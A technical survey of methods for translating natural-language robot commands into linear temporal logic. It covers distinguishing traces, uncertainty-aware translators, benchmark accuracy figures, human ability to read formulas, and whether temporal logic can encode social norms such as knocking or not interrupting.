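A user who can't read LTL may still know at once whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. A distinguishing trace, which satisfies one candidate formula and violates another, turns the choice between formulas into a question of this kind. For candidates A and B, a program can look for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬B:

1. It converts A and B into deterministic automata.
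2. In the automaton for B, it swaps the accepting and non-accepting states, so that the automaton accepts exactly the traces that violate B.
3. It runs the two automata side by side and searches for the shortest trace that both accept.
4. It describes the trace in words and asks whether the behaviour would be acceptable.

If the program finds no trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬B, it searches for one that satisfies B ∧ ¬A. If it finds none, the formulas are equivalent and it doesn't need to ask which was meant.

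The two readings of "Knock before you enter the office" are A, (¬enter) W knock, which restricts only the first entry, and B, which applies again each time the robot leaves. A search over the automata alone returns {knock}, {leave}, {enter}, in which the robot leaves an office it has never entered. Asking the user about this trace would only confuse them, so the program also needs a model of the building that rules out impossible moves. The shortest possible trace is then:

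| What the robot does | Automaton for A | Automaton for B |
|---|---|---|
| knocks | knocked | knocked |
| enters | knocked | knocked |
| leaves | knocked | not yet knocked |
| enters | knocked | violated |

The program can now ask: "The robot knocks, goes in, comes out and goes back in without knocking. Is that all right?" If the user says yes, B is wrong, and if the user says no, A is wrong. No trace satisfies B and violates A, so one question decides between them.

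The answer eliminates one formula but doesn't prove that the other is right. Someone who says no may want a knock on every visit, or may object to the robot going back at all. When there are more candidates, each answer eliminates at least one formula, and a well-chosen trace can eliminate half, so eight candidates take at least three questions in the worst case. Andresel and colleagues describe a system that works this way, LLMon, by Cohen, Havelund and colleagues (2025), which generates several interpretations of a requirement and uses distinguishing traces to help the user choose among them.

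### Letting language models judge the traces

NeuroSTAR, built by Saha and colleagues, finds distinguishing traces in the same way but uses language models to judge them. Its premise is that a model can judge one concrete trace more reliably than it can write a whole formula. Two models, each run at two levels of output randomness, write four candidate formulas. For each candidate, the program finds traces that only that candidate accepts and traces that the candidate rejects but another accepts. On the standard datasets, it selects up to five traces of each kind, none longer than five moments.

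A judge model then reads the sentence and classifies each trace as intended or unintended behaviour. The models that wrote the candidate formulas use these verdicts to revise them. The process stops when the verdicts require few further changes and at least two candidates accept nearly the same traces.

Saha and colleagues removed or reworded the ambiguous sentences in a set of robot commands. NeuroSTAR's formula was then equivalent to the reference formula 96.4 per cent of the time, while the same models, given the same examples but no traces, averaged 93.4 per cent. On a synthetic dataset, NeuroSTAR scored 100 per cent without the ambiguous sentences and 75.8 per cent with them, so those sentences seem to have caused its mistakes. The reference formulas in the synthetic dataset use the looser reading of words such as "first", and the models had no user to ask.

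NeuroSTAR also fails to detect a mistake when every model writes the same wrong formula. No trace distinguishes the candidates, so it returns that formula. Saha and colleagues accepted this risk because in their tests the models agreed on a correct formula much more often than on a wrong one.

Virginia's driving law has no reference formulas, so people judged the translations. For each formula, the program produced one of the shortest traces that violated it, and two of the researchers decided whether that trace also broke the law. A third settled disagreements. They agreed that it did for 89 of 106 laws (84 per cent). This test can reveal a formula that forbids too much, but it easily misses one that forbids too little. Suppose a user wants a knock on every visit and the translator produces (¬enter) W knock. The shortest violation is {enter}, an entry without a knock. The user would reject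 that behaviour too, so the wrong formula passes. Saha and colleagues present the test only as a necessary condition for a correct formula.

### Asking only when the model is unsure

Few users would put up with questions about every command. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, point out that nl2spec has no way to detect when it needs help, so the user has to check every translation. Their own translator estimates its uncertainty and asks only when several answers remain plausible. It builds the formula one symbol at a time, where a symbol is an operator or a proposition, and repeats these steps for each one:

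1. It asks GPT-4o for the next symbol ten times, discards invalid answers, merges synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle", and computes the share of the remaining answers that each symbol received.
2. It keeps every symbol whose share reaches a fixed threshold. If only one remains, that symbol goes into the formula.
3. If several remain, it puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the symbols that pass the threshold for both models.
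4. If there are still several, the user picks one. If the correct symbol isn't among them, the user stops the process and the translation counts as a failure.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for producing a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a developer has 99 calibration instructions with known formulas and accepts an error rate of 5 per cent. At each step, each of the two models gives the correct symbol in some share of its answers. An instruction's score is 1 minus the lowest of these shares, so a lowest share of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3. A high score means that at least one model rarely gave the correct symbol at some step.

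The developer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 95th, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 0.6, the translator keeps every symbol with a share of at least 1 − 0.6, or 0.4.

This works because a new instruction also has a score, although nobody can compute it without knowing the correct formula. If the instruction comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than the 95th calibration score. If it is no higher, the correct symbol has a share of at least 0.4 at every step, so the translator never discards it.

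The guarantee also assumes that the user picks the correct symbol whenever the translator offers it. A version of the translator that includes W among its operators might have written (¬enter) so far. If GPT-4o then answers U five times, W four times and "and" once, a threshold of 0.4 leaves U and W. Unless the second model rules one of them out, the user has to choose between two operators that, as Greenman and colleagues found, many people confuse. It would be easier for the user to say whether a distinguishing trace is acceptable, such as one in which the robot stays in the corridor all day and never knocks.

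Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the translator on 1,000 instructions for a robot that moves, picks things up, puts them down and takes pictures. Each of ten trials used 200 instructions for calibration and 20 for testing. They then tested the translator on unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring, without changing the calibration set.

| Target accuracy | Correct, familiar tasks | Instructions needing user help | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Instructions needing user help |
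|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On the familiar tasks, the translator came close to or exceeded its targets with very little help from users. The second model accounts for most of the reduction in user help, since without it accuracy was similar but users had to help with 30 to 36.5 per cent of instructions. In a separate test, a version that always accepted GPT-4o's most frequent answer without asking for help was correct 87.4 per cent of the time.

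The unfamiliar tasks broke the assumption that new instructions resemble the calibration set, and accuracy fell well below the targets. With a target accuracy of 99 per cent, 15.5 per cent of the translations failed, but the translator asked for help with only 6 per cent of instructions. It often failed without asking, which makes it risky for a household robot whose owner keeps adding new kinds of rules.

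Even on familiar tasks, a formula counts as "correct" if it matches the reading of whoever prepared the calibration set. In one example, the robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" delivering a pass. The reference formula lets the robot begin the delivery at any time. On another reading, it may begin only after reaching street 4, but a formula with that meaning counts as an error. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer if the eventual user interprets such sentences differently. The method measures whether the models agree with themselves and each other, and they can agree on one reading even when the sentence is ambiguous.

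### What automatic checks can catch

Software can catch some mistakes without the user's help. Andresel and colleagues' toolchain, LTLGuard, uses small language models that a company can run on its own computers, so it can keep confidential requirements in-house. LTLGuard restricts the output to LTL's grammar and sends any remaining syntax errors back to the model. A solver then checks whether the formulas are consistent, meaning that at least one trace satisfies them all. If none does, LTLGuard reports a small set of formulas that contradict one another, similar to SLURP's minimal core.

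Andresel and colleagues tried this on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The translation is

G (request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

which no trace satisfies. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as G ¬request, which forbids requests altogether. The solver again found a contradiction, but this time between "no requests" and "some request". An engineer who looks at those two formulas can see that the translation is wrong. For two other wordings, one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula is then satisfiable, so the check misses the conflict.

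Without the third requirement, a trace with no requests satisfies the other two. The solver then reports no problem, because consistency requires only one satisfying trace, even if nothing useful happens in it.

A consistency check also can't show which of two sensible readings was meant. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", the reference formula was G F safe, which requires safe states again and again, but LTLGuard produced F safe, which requires only one. Both formulas pass every check. With the full LTLGuard system, Mistral-7B produced valid LTL for 92.8 per cent of 70 requirements, but only 38.5 per cent of its formulas were equivalent to the reference.

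One component of LTLGuard can carry information about intent. Before translating a sentence, the system retrieves solved examples with similar wording and adds them to the prompt. For instance, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" may refer to moments when both a and b are false or when at least one is. When the collection contained a near-identical example, the system followed that example's reading, and when the researchers changed the stored formula, the translation changed too. A team could therefore choose a reading once and store it as an example. But the system would also apply that reading for a user who means the other one.

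### Can people judge a formula?

Several of these methods end with a person reading a formula or part of one. Greenman and colleagues tested how well people do this in four rounds, three with students from a university logic course (90, 57 and 11 of them) and one with 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. In the last three rounds, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether particular traces satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

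Reading was easier than writing, but participants still made many mistakes. In the last three rounds, the 57 students got 23 per cent of their English translations wrong, the researchers 15 per cent, and the 11 students 24 per cent.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave a harder task to 62 adults, who were members of the public and people from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for the blue team, some plan that satisfied it could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

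Participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly on average, although they earned money for each correct answer. Random guessing among the three options would give about 33 per cent. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Overall, participants were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

Participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. It is dangerous when a user has to approve a robot's rules, because the user is likely to accept a rule that permits too much.

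### Formula, paraphrase or trace

Siu and colleagues presented each specification in one of three formats: a formula, an indented English text that spelled out the symbols, or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so their results don't support putting the formula into English as a remedy. Better-written paraphrases might still help, since the English text they tested followed the formula closely.

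A paraphrase can also bring back the ambiguity that the formula removed. Greenman and colleagues note that someone might translate "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on", which doesn't specify whether green ever has to come on. For the knocking rule, a useful paraphrase would state the consequence: "The robot must knock before its first visit, but may walk in after that."

A trace shows such a consequence directly. In Greenman and colleagues' study of 57 students, about 12 per cent of answers to the trace questions contained identifiable errors, fewer than for the translation questions. Those students had to compare the trace with a formula, whereas a user choosing between readings only has to compare it with what they want. The user's task should therefore be easier, though neither study tested this.

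Asking users only whether a proposed rule looks right leaves their answers open to the affirmation bias. A program can instead describe a behaviour that the rule permits and a rival reading forbids, which gives the user something specific to object to. Greenman and colleagues suggest a similar change to their own tests, in which some participants said that a formula made a light blink forever, although it also allows the light never to come on. They suggest that the participants might have noticed this if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

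A program can find a distinguishing trace only between readings that some translator has proposed. If every translator turns "Never go into the laboratory" into G ¬lab, nothing prompts the program to ask what the robot should do in a fire.

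## How accurate are current translators?

Published accuracy figures for recent translators range from below 50 per cent to 100 per cent. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as correct and which sentences they tested.

### What counts as a correct translation

The simplest measure is whether the translator's output is identical to the reference formula. Suppose the reference for "Never go into the laboratory" is G ¬lab and a translator writes ¬F lab. The same traces satisfy both formulas, but the translation would be marked wrong in a text comparison. F ¬lab differs from the reference by only one letter, yet it only requires the robot to be outside the laboratory at some moment.

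Most recent studies therefore test for equivalence. A program such as Spot, a toolkit for LTL and automata, accepts a translation if it is true of exactly the same traces as the reference formula. This test can be stricter than a user would be. For example, (¬enter) W knock and (¬enter) W (knock ∧ ¬enter) disagree only if the robot knocks and enters at the same moment. A robot that takes one action at a time can't do that, but the checker will count the formulas as different unless that constraint is included in the check.

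Checking whether lifted formulas are equivalent also doesn't test grounding, the step that links each phrase to a proposition. Grounding accuracy measures how often the system links a phrase to the right proposition.

Researchers can also count how often the robot carries out the command, which lets them compare translators with systems that never write a formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested one such system, CMAS, which uses language models to write the robot's plan directly. CMAS succeeded on 88 per cent of 182 tasks, about the same as their translator when the translator never asked for help. But a robot can succeed despite a mistranslation. If "Go to the bank and stay out of the laboratory" becomes F bank, the robot still succeeds whenever its route avoids the laboratory.

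Some studies use a language model to judge the formulas. Aruta and colleagues compared such judges with human experts and found that the strongest proprietary models were the least reliable. These models often rejected formulas that faithfully reworded the reference, even ones they had written themselves.

### Lifting, translation and grounding

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that supplies the correct answer after each step. Researchers can therefore find which step went wrong, which they can't do from an overall score. The benchmark has more than 7,000 entries each for a warehouse, traffic-light control, and search and rescue. The researchers created the entries from 43 pairs of lifted sentences and formulas, 36 of them from nl2spec's expert-written set, by filling the placeholders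 with actions and objects.

One warehouse sentence mentions dropping off "the long chair" at the loading dock. A system has to recognise the whole drop-off phrase as one proposition (lifting), work out the logic around it (translation) and link it to deliver(bench, loading_dock) (grounding). The table gives the best result for each step when the system received correct input.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
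|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: overlap with the correct phrases | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation: correct lifted formulas | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding: correct propositions | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding: sentences with every proposition correct | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |

English and colleagues conclude that existing systems lift and translate reliably but struggle with grounding. However, the 100 per cent comes from NL2TL's fine-tuned T5 model. The benchmark has only 43 lifted formulas, so the model was probably trained on all of them. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) gave VLTL-Bench's requirements to Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger and newer model without this training. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it scored 76.2 per cent.

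Some of that gap may come from the benchmark's conventions. One lifted sentence begins "If prop_1 holds" and requires prop_3 two steps later, provided that prop_2 holds in between. With *a*, *b* and *c* for the three propositions, the reference formula is

G ((a ∧ X b) → X X c)

The sentence doesn't say "always", but a translator that leaves out the G is marked wrong. The trace { }, {a}, {b}, { } satisfies only the version without the G. A model trained on the benchmark can learn that the expected formula includes a G, but another model has to guess. Examples in the prompt can also teach such conventions. When Sundarsingh and colleagues added their own examples to Lang2LTL's prompt, its accuracy on their instructions rose from 53.5 to 82.9 per cent.

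The grounding scores have a different problem, because the models had to guess the software's names for items, such as *bench* for a long chair. In one set-up, they received a file describing the warehouse. As printed in the paper, the file lists the possible actions and says that items have names, but doesn't give the names. In the other set-up, they received only worked examples. A real robot's software would normally have a list of names, so the 13 per cent is weak evidence of how well a model would choose from one. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini.

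For the whole process, the best combination of components scored 54.4 per cent on search and rescue, 60.1 on traffic lights and 46.2 on the warehouse. The warehouse figure is too high to be the share of fully correct formulas, since at most 13 per cent of warehouse sentences had every proposition grounded correctly. Eight of the paper's nine end-to-end scores are identical to its results for a weaker test, in which a formula passes if one sample trace satisfies it and another violates it. For the knocking rule, the first trace could be {knock} followed by {enter}, and the second {enter} alone. The formula F knock passes this test, although it lets the robot enter first and knock later.

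### More complex rules

VLTL-Bench has only 43 lifted formulas, too few to show how accuracy changes as rules become more complex. Bayat and colleagues generated random formulas with up to 80 symbols and nine levels of nested temporal operators. A program turned each formula into stiff English, and three language models paraphrased the result, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the five models tested, translating 67.7 per cent correctly without examples and 69.0 per cent with them.

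All five models did worse on more complex formulas. In a regression that separated several kinds of complexity, larger automata, longer formulas and deeper nesting all made errors more likely, but the length of the English sentence significantly predicted errors for only one model. So a long sentence that forbids ten rooms may be easier to translate than a short one with an "until" inside a "whenever". Few people would give a robot a rule with nine nested operators, so the models' average accuracy probably understates how well they translate everyday rules.

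The researchers also replaced the placeholders with coloured regions and had a language model reword the sentences as robot commands. Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4 per cent of these correctly. The planner found a controller for 97.3 per cent of the correct translations that it supported, and every controller satisfied its formula.

Bayat and colleagues attribute the lower score on commands partly to grounding, but the rewording may also have changed some meanings. Bad paraphrases had already caused many apparent translation errors in their main dataset. They reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed to translate and eventually rewrote 29.3 per cent of all paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points. They may have missed other bad paraphrases, because they skipped any that at least one model had translated as expected.

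### A translator that answers questions

Schön and colleagues wanted a translator that could run on a robot's own computer. The model that answers its fixed questions is a classifier, which reads an instruction and gives each possible answer a probability instead of generating text. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough:

| Question | Answer |
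|---|---|
| Does the instruction include a place to visit? | yes |
| Which place? | street_5 |
| Does it include a place to avoid? | yes |
| Which place? | parking_lot_2 |

A fixed program puts F before the place to visit and G ¬ before the place to avoid, then joins the parts:

F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

The full list also has questions about how many places there are, in what order the robot should visit them and what it should do there. The model has a separate output for each question, so it can answer them all in one pass. It has 421 million parameters and takes about a second per instruction on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

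In the first test below, the list could express 674 of the 678 intended formulas, so the translator's accuracy could be at most 99.4 per cent. It scored 80.0 per cent, which means nearly all its mistakes came from answering the list's questions wrongly rather than from missing questions.

The list also gives some ambiguous words a single meaning. For example, its formula for avoiding something until an event occurs uses U. If a similar list covered knocking, "Do not enter until you have knocked" would always become (¬enter) U knock, even if the user meant W.

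The second version, for nested rules, chooses the formula's symbols from the outside inwards. For example, "Whenever you knock, stay out until someone answers" becomes G (knock → ((¬enter) U answer)). The model would choose G, then →, then *knock* and U, then ¬ and *answer*, and finally *enter*. Each round fills all the positions the previous one opened, but a mistake in an early round affects everything below it.

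The researchers compared their translators with small language models fine-tuned on the same tasks and with two large models in the cloud. Each score is the percentage of a model's formulas that are equivalent to the reference.

| Test | Schön and colleagues' translator | Best fine-tuned small model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 robot instructions | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
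| 1,992 sentences with new formula shapes | 66.3 | 52.2 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 95.4 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 96.2 |

The first test uses instructions from Sundarsingh and colleagues' dataset, and the second uses sentences about coloured regions from Bayat and colleagues. "New" means absent from the local translators' training data. Nobody outside the companies knows which formulas the cloud models were trained on.

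The cloud models had one run each, with Astra set to low reasoning effort and Opus at its default. These results are not enough to rank the two, which differ by about six of the 599 mine-rover commands. The gap between either cloud model and the question-answering translator is larger on the first two tests, at seven to eleven percentage points.

Every system did worst on formulas with new arrangements of operators. When Schön and colleagues trained their translator only on the 4,680 original sentences, it scored 44.1 per cent, and in the run they examined, 96 per cent of its errors were formulas with the operators arranged wrongly. Adding more than 23,000 generated sentences, which covered a wider range of arrangements, raised the score to 66.3 per cent.

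### Why a fixed vocabulary helps

The mine rover has 36 atomic propositions, which cover its places, actions, sensor readings, battery and blasting procedure. Every translator chooses from this list instead of inventing names for places, so grounding becomes a multiple-choice question and requires nothing like the search for *bench*. The translator can also be trained on many ways of referring to the same place.

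A fixed vocabulary isn't enough, though. Schön and colleagues gave the same 36 propositions, along with rules and examples, to 20 small language models that had no training on the task. The best translated 33.7 per cent of the commands correctly.

The comparison also can't show how much of the high accuracy is due to the vocabulary. The researchers built every rover command from one to three instances of eleven known patterns and designed the questions to cover all eleven patterns, so the logic was familiar as well as the names. Wording still made a difference. The question-answering translator scored 95.4 per cent on the paraphrased rover commands in the main test, and 98.9 and 99.3 per cent on two further sets without that paraphrasing.

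### From one command to a set of rules

A household or hospital robot would need many rules, and a high score for individual sentences can still leave a good chance of at least one error. If each translation is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all n rules are correct with probability pⁿ. For 20 rules:

| Accuracy per rule | All 20 correct | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
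| 97.2% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 91.0% | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 74.0% | 0.002 | 5.2 |

These are Claude Opus 5.5's scores on the three tests. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all 20 rules right, a translator would need to be about 99.5 per cent accurate on each rule.

Errors probably aren't independent. For example, a translator may get every rule containing "before" wrong and all the others right. For the same average number of errors, concentrating them in fewer sets leaves more sets fully correct. At 97.2 per cent accuracy, the chance of a fully correct set could be anywhere from 0.44, if no two errors occur in the same set, to 0.972, if the rules in each set are either all right or all wrong. The mine-rover score is per command, and one command can contain up to three requirements, so accuracy per requirement may be higher.

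On the other hand, a household's rules may differ from the test sentences in wording and logic, which would tend to lower accuracy. A single error can also matter a great deal. If the formula for "Never go into the laboratory" is wrong, the robot may go in even if the other 19 formulas are right.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests have only one reference formula per sentence, even where a careful reader could choose another. The 678 robot instructions come from a dataset whose creators acknowledge this problem, and Schön and colleagues also found typing errors and inconsistent names in it. Some of the 9 per cent of Opus 5.5's translations that were marked wrong may therefore be reasonable, but the published scores don't show how many.

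Ordinary users also wrote few of the sentences. Language models paraphrased the 599 rover commands and most of Bayat and colleagues' sentences, and Schön and colleagues note that human-written instructions are scarce. People speaking to a robot leave words out, correct themselves and refer to things they mentioned earlier. A paraphrase of a complete formula is unlikely to have any of these features.

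Most of the commands are about going to places and handling objects. Larger collections cover other subjects. *NeuroNL2LTL* uses one with 218,871 requirements in thirteen technical domains, including medical devices, home automation and banking transactions, but none covers social behaviour.

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how accurately translators handle social rules, such as not interrupting a conversation or knocking before entering. Among the closest examples, Sundarsingh and colleagues included commands to greet people and answer their questions, but these are tasks to perform in order, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy separately. The mine rover must hold still when a person is nearby, but this is a safety rule, and the rover has a ready-made sensor reading for "person". Saha and colleagues translated real rules of conduct from Virginia's driving law, but lawmakers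 had already written those rules out in detail, and there were no reference formulas for the translations. The 97.2 per cent result for rover commands is therefore weak evidence about a rule such as "Don't interrupt people", because someone must first decide what counts as an interruption.

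## Can temporal logic express a social norm?

"Don't interrupt people" is a social norm, a rule that members of a community expect one another to follow in a given context. A translator might turn it into G (speaking → ¬interrupt), where *speaking* is true while a person is talking and *interrupt* is true when the robot talks over them. How much of the norm this formula captures depends on what counts as part of a norm.

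### The parts of a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction with five parts:

- the community in which it exists;
- the context in which it applies, such as a library or a meeting;
- the action it concerns;
- its deontic force, meaning whether people prescribe or prohibit the action and how strongly they demand this of one another;
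- its prevalence, meaning how widely the community obeys it.

Unlike a habit, a norm has force, meaning that people expect each other to follow it. For example, many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they expect others to queue for coffee.

Malle and colleagues ran two experiments on how closely norms depend on context. In the first, 80 people each saw pictures of four of eight scenes, such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. They had up to 60 seconds per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and listed the ten most common prescriptions and ten most common prohibitions for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5 per cent) appeared in only one scene's list, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions (46 per cent).

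In the second experiment, 100 people judged whether actions were prescribed or prohibited in four scenes. Half of the actions for each scene came from its own list and half from other scenes' lists. People accepted more than 90 per cent of a scene's own prescriptions and about half of those from other scenes. For prohibitions, the figures were much closer, at roughly 80 and 70 per cent.

The exact percentages depend on the choice of scenes, since a classroom would probably share more norms with a library than a beach would. Even so, a robot can keep many of its prohibitions from room to room but needs a new set of prescriptions for almost every room.

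An LTL formula keeps the action and, in a limited sense, the context. In the formula above, the single proposition *speaking* stands for the context, but recognising a context can be much harder than this example suggests. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) note in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that it can depend on the place, the time, the kind of event, and who is present in what role. The labelling function must do all of this recognition.

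The formula also shows whether the norm requires or excludes the action, but not how strongly. "Interrupting is frowned upon" and "interrupting is forbidden" both become G (speaking → ¬interrupt). The formula also omits the community and the prevalence. As a result, a habit and a norm can have formulas of the same form, such as G (coffee → milk) and G (coffee → queued).

### What happens and what ought to happen

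Some researchers write norms directly as LTL formulas that the agent's behaviour must satisfy. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, give the example of a search-and-rescue robot that must tell its fellow searchers that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another. Simplified, this is the knocking rule with a trigger in front:

G (surveyed → ((¬move) W notify))

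Their system blocks actions that the norms forbid and triggers actions that the norms require. It doesn't cover what the agent should do when it cannot comply with every norm.

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) objects that norms differ from other constraints because people can break them without contradiction. If an engineer's model of a door includes G ¬open and the door opens, the model is wrong. But a robot that interrupts someone has violated the norm against interrupting, which is still in force.

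Deontic logics, which have an operator O for "it is obligatory that", can represent a duty and its violation together. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives the example of Jade, who has a duty to drive on the left but drives on the right. The formulas "O left" and "¬left" are consistent and describe her violation, whereas in LTL "G left" ("always left") contradicts "¬left".

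### Testing the Privacy Act example

Governatori supports his objection with an invented Privacy Act, which has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anyone who collects it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so section 3 makes the medical collection illegal. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed.

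To write the Act in LTL, he uses G ¬a for "a is forbidden" and F a for "a is permitted". His reason for the second choice is that deontic logics usually define "permitted" as "not forbidden", and F a is equivalent to ¬G ¬a. Using words for his letters, and writing out a special operator that he defines for compensation, the Act becomes:

N1: ¬order → (G ¬personal ∨ F (personal ∧ F destroy))

N2: order → F personal

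N3: G ¬personal → G ¬medical

N4: F personal → F medical

The company's trace is {personal, medical}, {destroy}, after which nothing happens. It satisfies all four formulas, although the company broke the law. The problem is that N3 restricts medical collection only if nobody ever collects personal information. The company broke section 1 by collecting personal information, so the formula also exempts it from section 3.

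Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this encoding, not in LTL. N2, for example, is supposed to allow the holder of a court order to collect information, but it actually requires them to. Alechina and colleagues instead write one formula for each legal outcome:

- **Fully compliant:** G (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- **Weakly compliant:** F (¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G ((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G (¬order → ¬medical)
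- **Violating:** F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

Every trace satisfies exactly one of these. Four short traces show how the two encodings compare with the Act.

| Trace | Under the Act | N1–N4 | Alechina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| {personal, medical}, {destroy} | illegal | satisfied | violating |
| {personal}, {destroy} | excused | N4 fails | weakly compliant |
| {order} | legal | N2 fails | fully compliant |
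| {order, personal} | legal | N4 fails | fully compliant |

Governatori's encoding gets all four wrong. It even rejects the company that collects only personal information and destroys it, and accepts the one that also collects medical information. The errors come from his use of F for permission. F personal is equivalent to ¬G ¬personal, which is true when someone collects personal information, whether or not a prohibition exists, so it can't mean that there is no prohibition.

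The reply has a gap of its own. A company that reads the information and then destroys it counts as weakly compliant, although section 2 requires destruction *before* access. The paper acknowledges this and suggests replacing the plain proposition for destruction with (¬read) U destroy.

Governatori concedes that his example shows only that one encoding fails. But he argues that anyone who writes formulas for legal and illegal traces must first work out which traces are legal, so the logic adds nothing. He is partly right. Section 3 refers to *permission* to collect personal information, but none of the three formulas has a term for permission. Alechina and colleagues worked out that permission depends on a court order and wrote *order* instead. If an amendment also allowed collection with the person's consent, someone would have to notice that the condition on medical information must change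 too.

But the formulas are still useful. A person has to interpret the Act only once, and a program can then classify any number of new traces, as a robot must when it applies its rules.

### Duties that follow a violation

Governatori's section 2 concerns what someone can do after breaking a rule. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because another duty has been broken, as in "Don't interrupt. If you do, apologise." The obvious translation joins two formulas:

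G ¬interrupt ∧ G (interrupt → F apologise)

(Here *interrupt* already implies that someone was speaking.) The formula is false both for a robot that interrupts and apologises and for one that interrupts and doesn't, because both violate G ¬interrupt. After an interruption, the probability of satisfying the formula is zero whatever the robot does, so a planner that maximises this probability does not favour apologising.

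The second half of the formula has no effect. If the robot never interrupts, the condition about apologies is automatically true, so the whole formula is equivalent to G ¬interrupt. An equivalence checker would accept G ¬interrupt as a correct translation of the two sentences, even though it omits the apology.

Keeping only G (interrupt → F apologise) causes the opposite problem. A robot that interrupts all day and apologises each time satisfies this formula just as well as a robot that never interrupts. There are three outcomes to rank, from best to worst: not interrupting, interrupting and apologising, and interrupting without apologising. A single formula can't rank all three because it is only true or false.

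### Describing the violation instead

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, accept that no LTL formula faithfully represents an obligation. Instead, they use LTLf to write a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent violates the norm. They give one for each of three kinds of duty. In these formulas, *b* is the trigger, *a* is what the agent must do or keep true, and *d* is a deadline.

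| Duty when b occurs | Violation specification |
|---|---|
| a must be true immediately | F (b ∧ ¬a) |
| a must stay true until d | F (b ∧ ((¬d) U (¬a))) |
| a must become true before d | F (b ∧ ((¬a) U d)) |

A robot that must be silent whenever someone speaks has an immediate duty, which it violates if F (speaking ∧ ¬silent) is true. If a person asks it to be silent until the meeting ends, it has a duty to maintain silence. The violation specification is

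F (request ∧ ((¬end) U (¬silent)))

which is true if the robot makes a noise after the request and the meeting hasn't ended at any earlier moment. On the trace {request, silent}, {end}, the robot starts talking at the very moment the meeting ends, and the formula counts this as a violation. To allow it, the last part would have to be ¬silent ∧ ¬end.

An apology is something to achieve before a deadline, such as the end of the conversation. The two norms then have these violation specifications:

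V1: F interrupt

V2: F (interrupt ∧ ((¬apologise) U end))

Counting the violations puts the three outcomes in the right order.

| Trace | V1 | V2 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| { }, { }, {end} | false | false | 0 |
| {interrupt}, {apologise}, {end} | true | false | 1 |
| {interrupt}, { }, {end} | true | true | 2 |

If the apology is due only by the end of the conversation, a robot could avoid the penalty by keeping the conversation going. On the trace {interrupt}, { }, { }, the conversation never ends, so V2 stays false and the missing apology is not penalized. A time limit, such as one minute after the interruption, would remove this loophole because the robot cannot influence the clock.

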